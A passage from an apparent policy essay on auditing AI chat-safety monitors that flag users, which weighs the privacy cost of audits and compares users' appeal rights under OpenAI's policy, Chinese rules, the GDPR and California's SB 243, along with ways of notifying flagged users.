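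Auditing a monitor for missed cases creates its own privacy problem, because auditors have to read conversations that raised no alarm, and most of those belong to people who were never in danger. Auditors could reduce the intrusion by using test accounts first, then reading a limited sample from users who had agreed to take part. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the estimate of recall would be less certain.

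Users also need a way to challenge the monitor's conclusions. OpenAI lets people appeal enforcement decisions such as bans. China requires companies to provide a complaints channel, publish response deadlines and tell users the result. Under the GDPR, people can ask for their data and have errors corrected. They can also contest significant decisions made solely by software, but this right doesn't cover decisions that a person has genuinely reviewed. California lets people sue over violations of SB 243, but a false alarm is not in itself a violation.

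People can't appeal a flag they never learn about. A banned user knows there is something to appeal, but a novelist may not know that a safety note describes her as suicidal because of a character's monologue. Companies could show users the safety notes about them and let them add a correction, which a later reviewer would read alongside the original. Telling a user immediately is harder to justify when the company has reported them to the police, since it could warn someone who is planning violence. The company could instead tell the user after the police finish their inquiries, so that an innocent person could at least get the record corrected.
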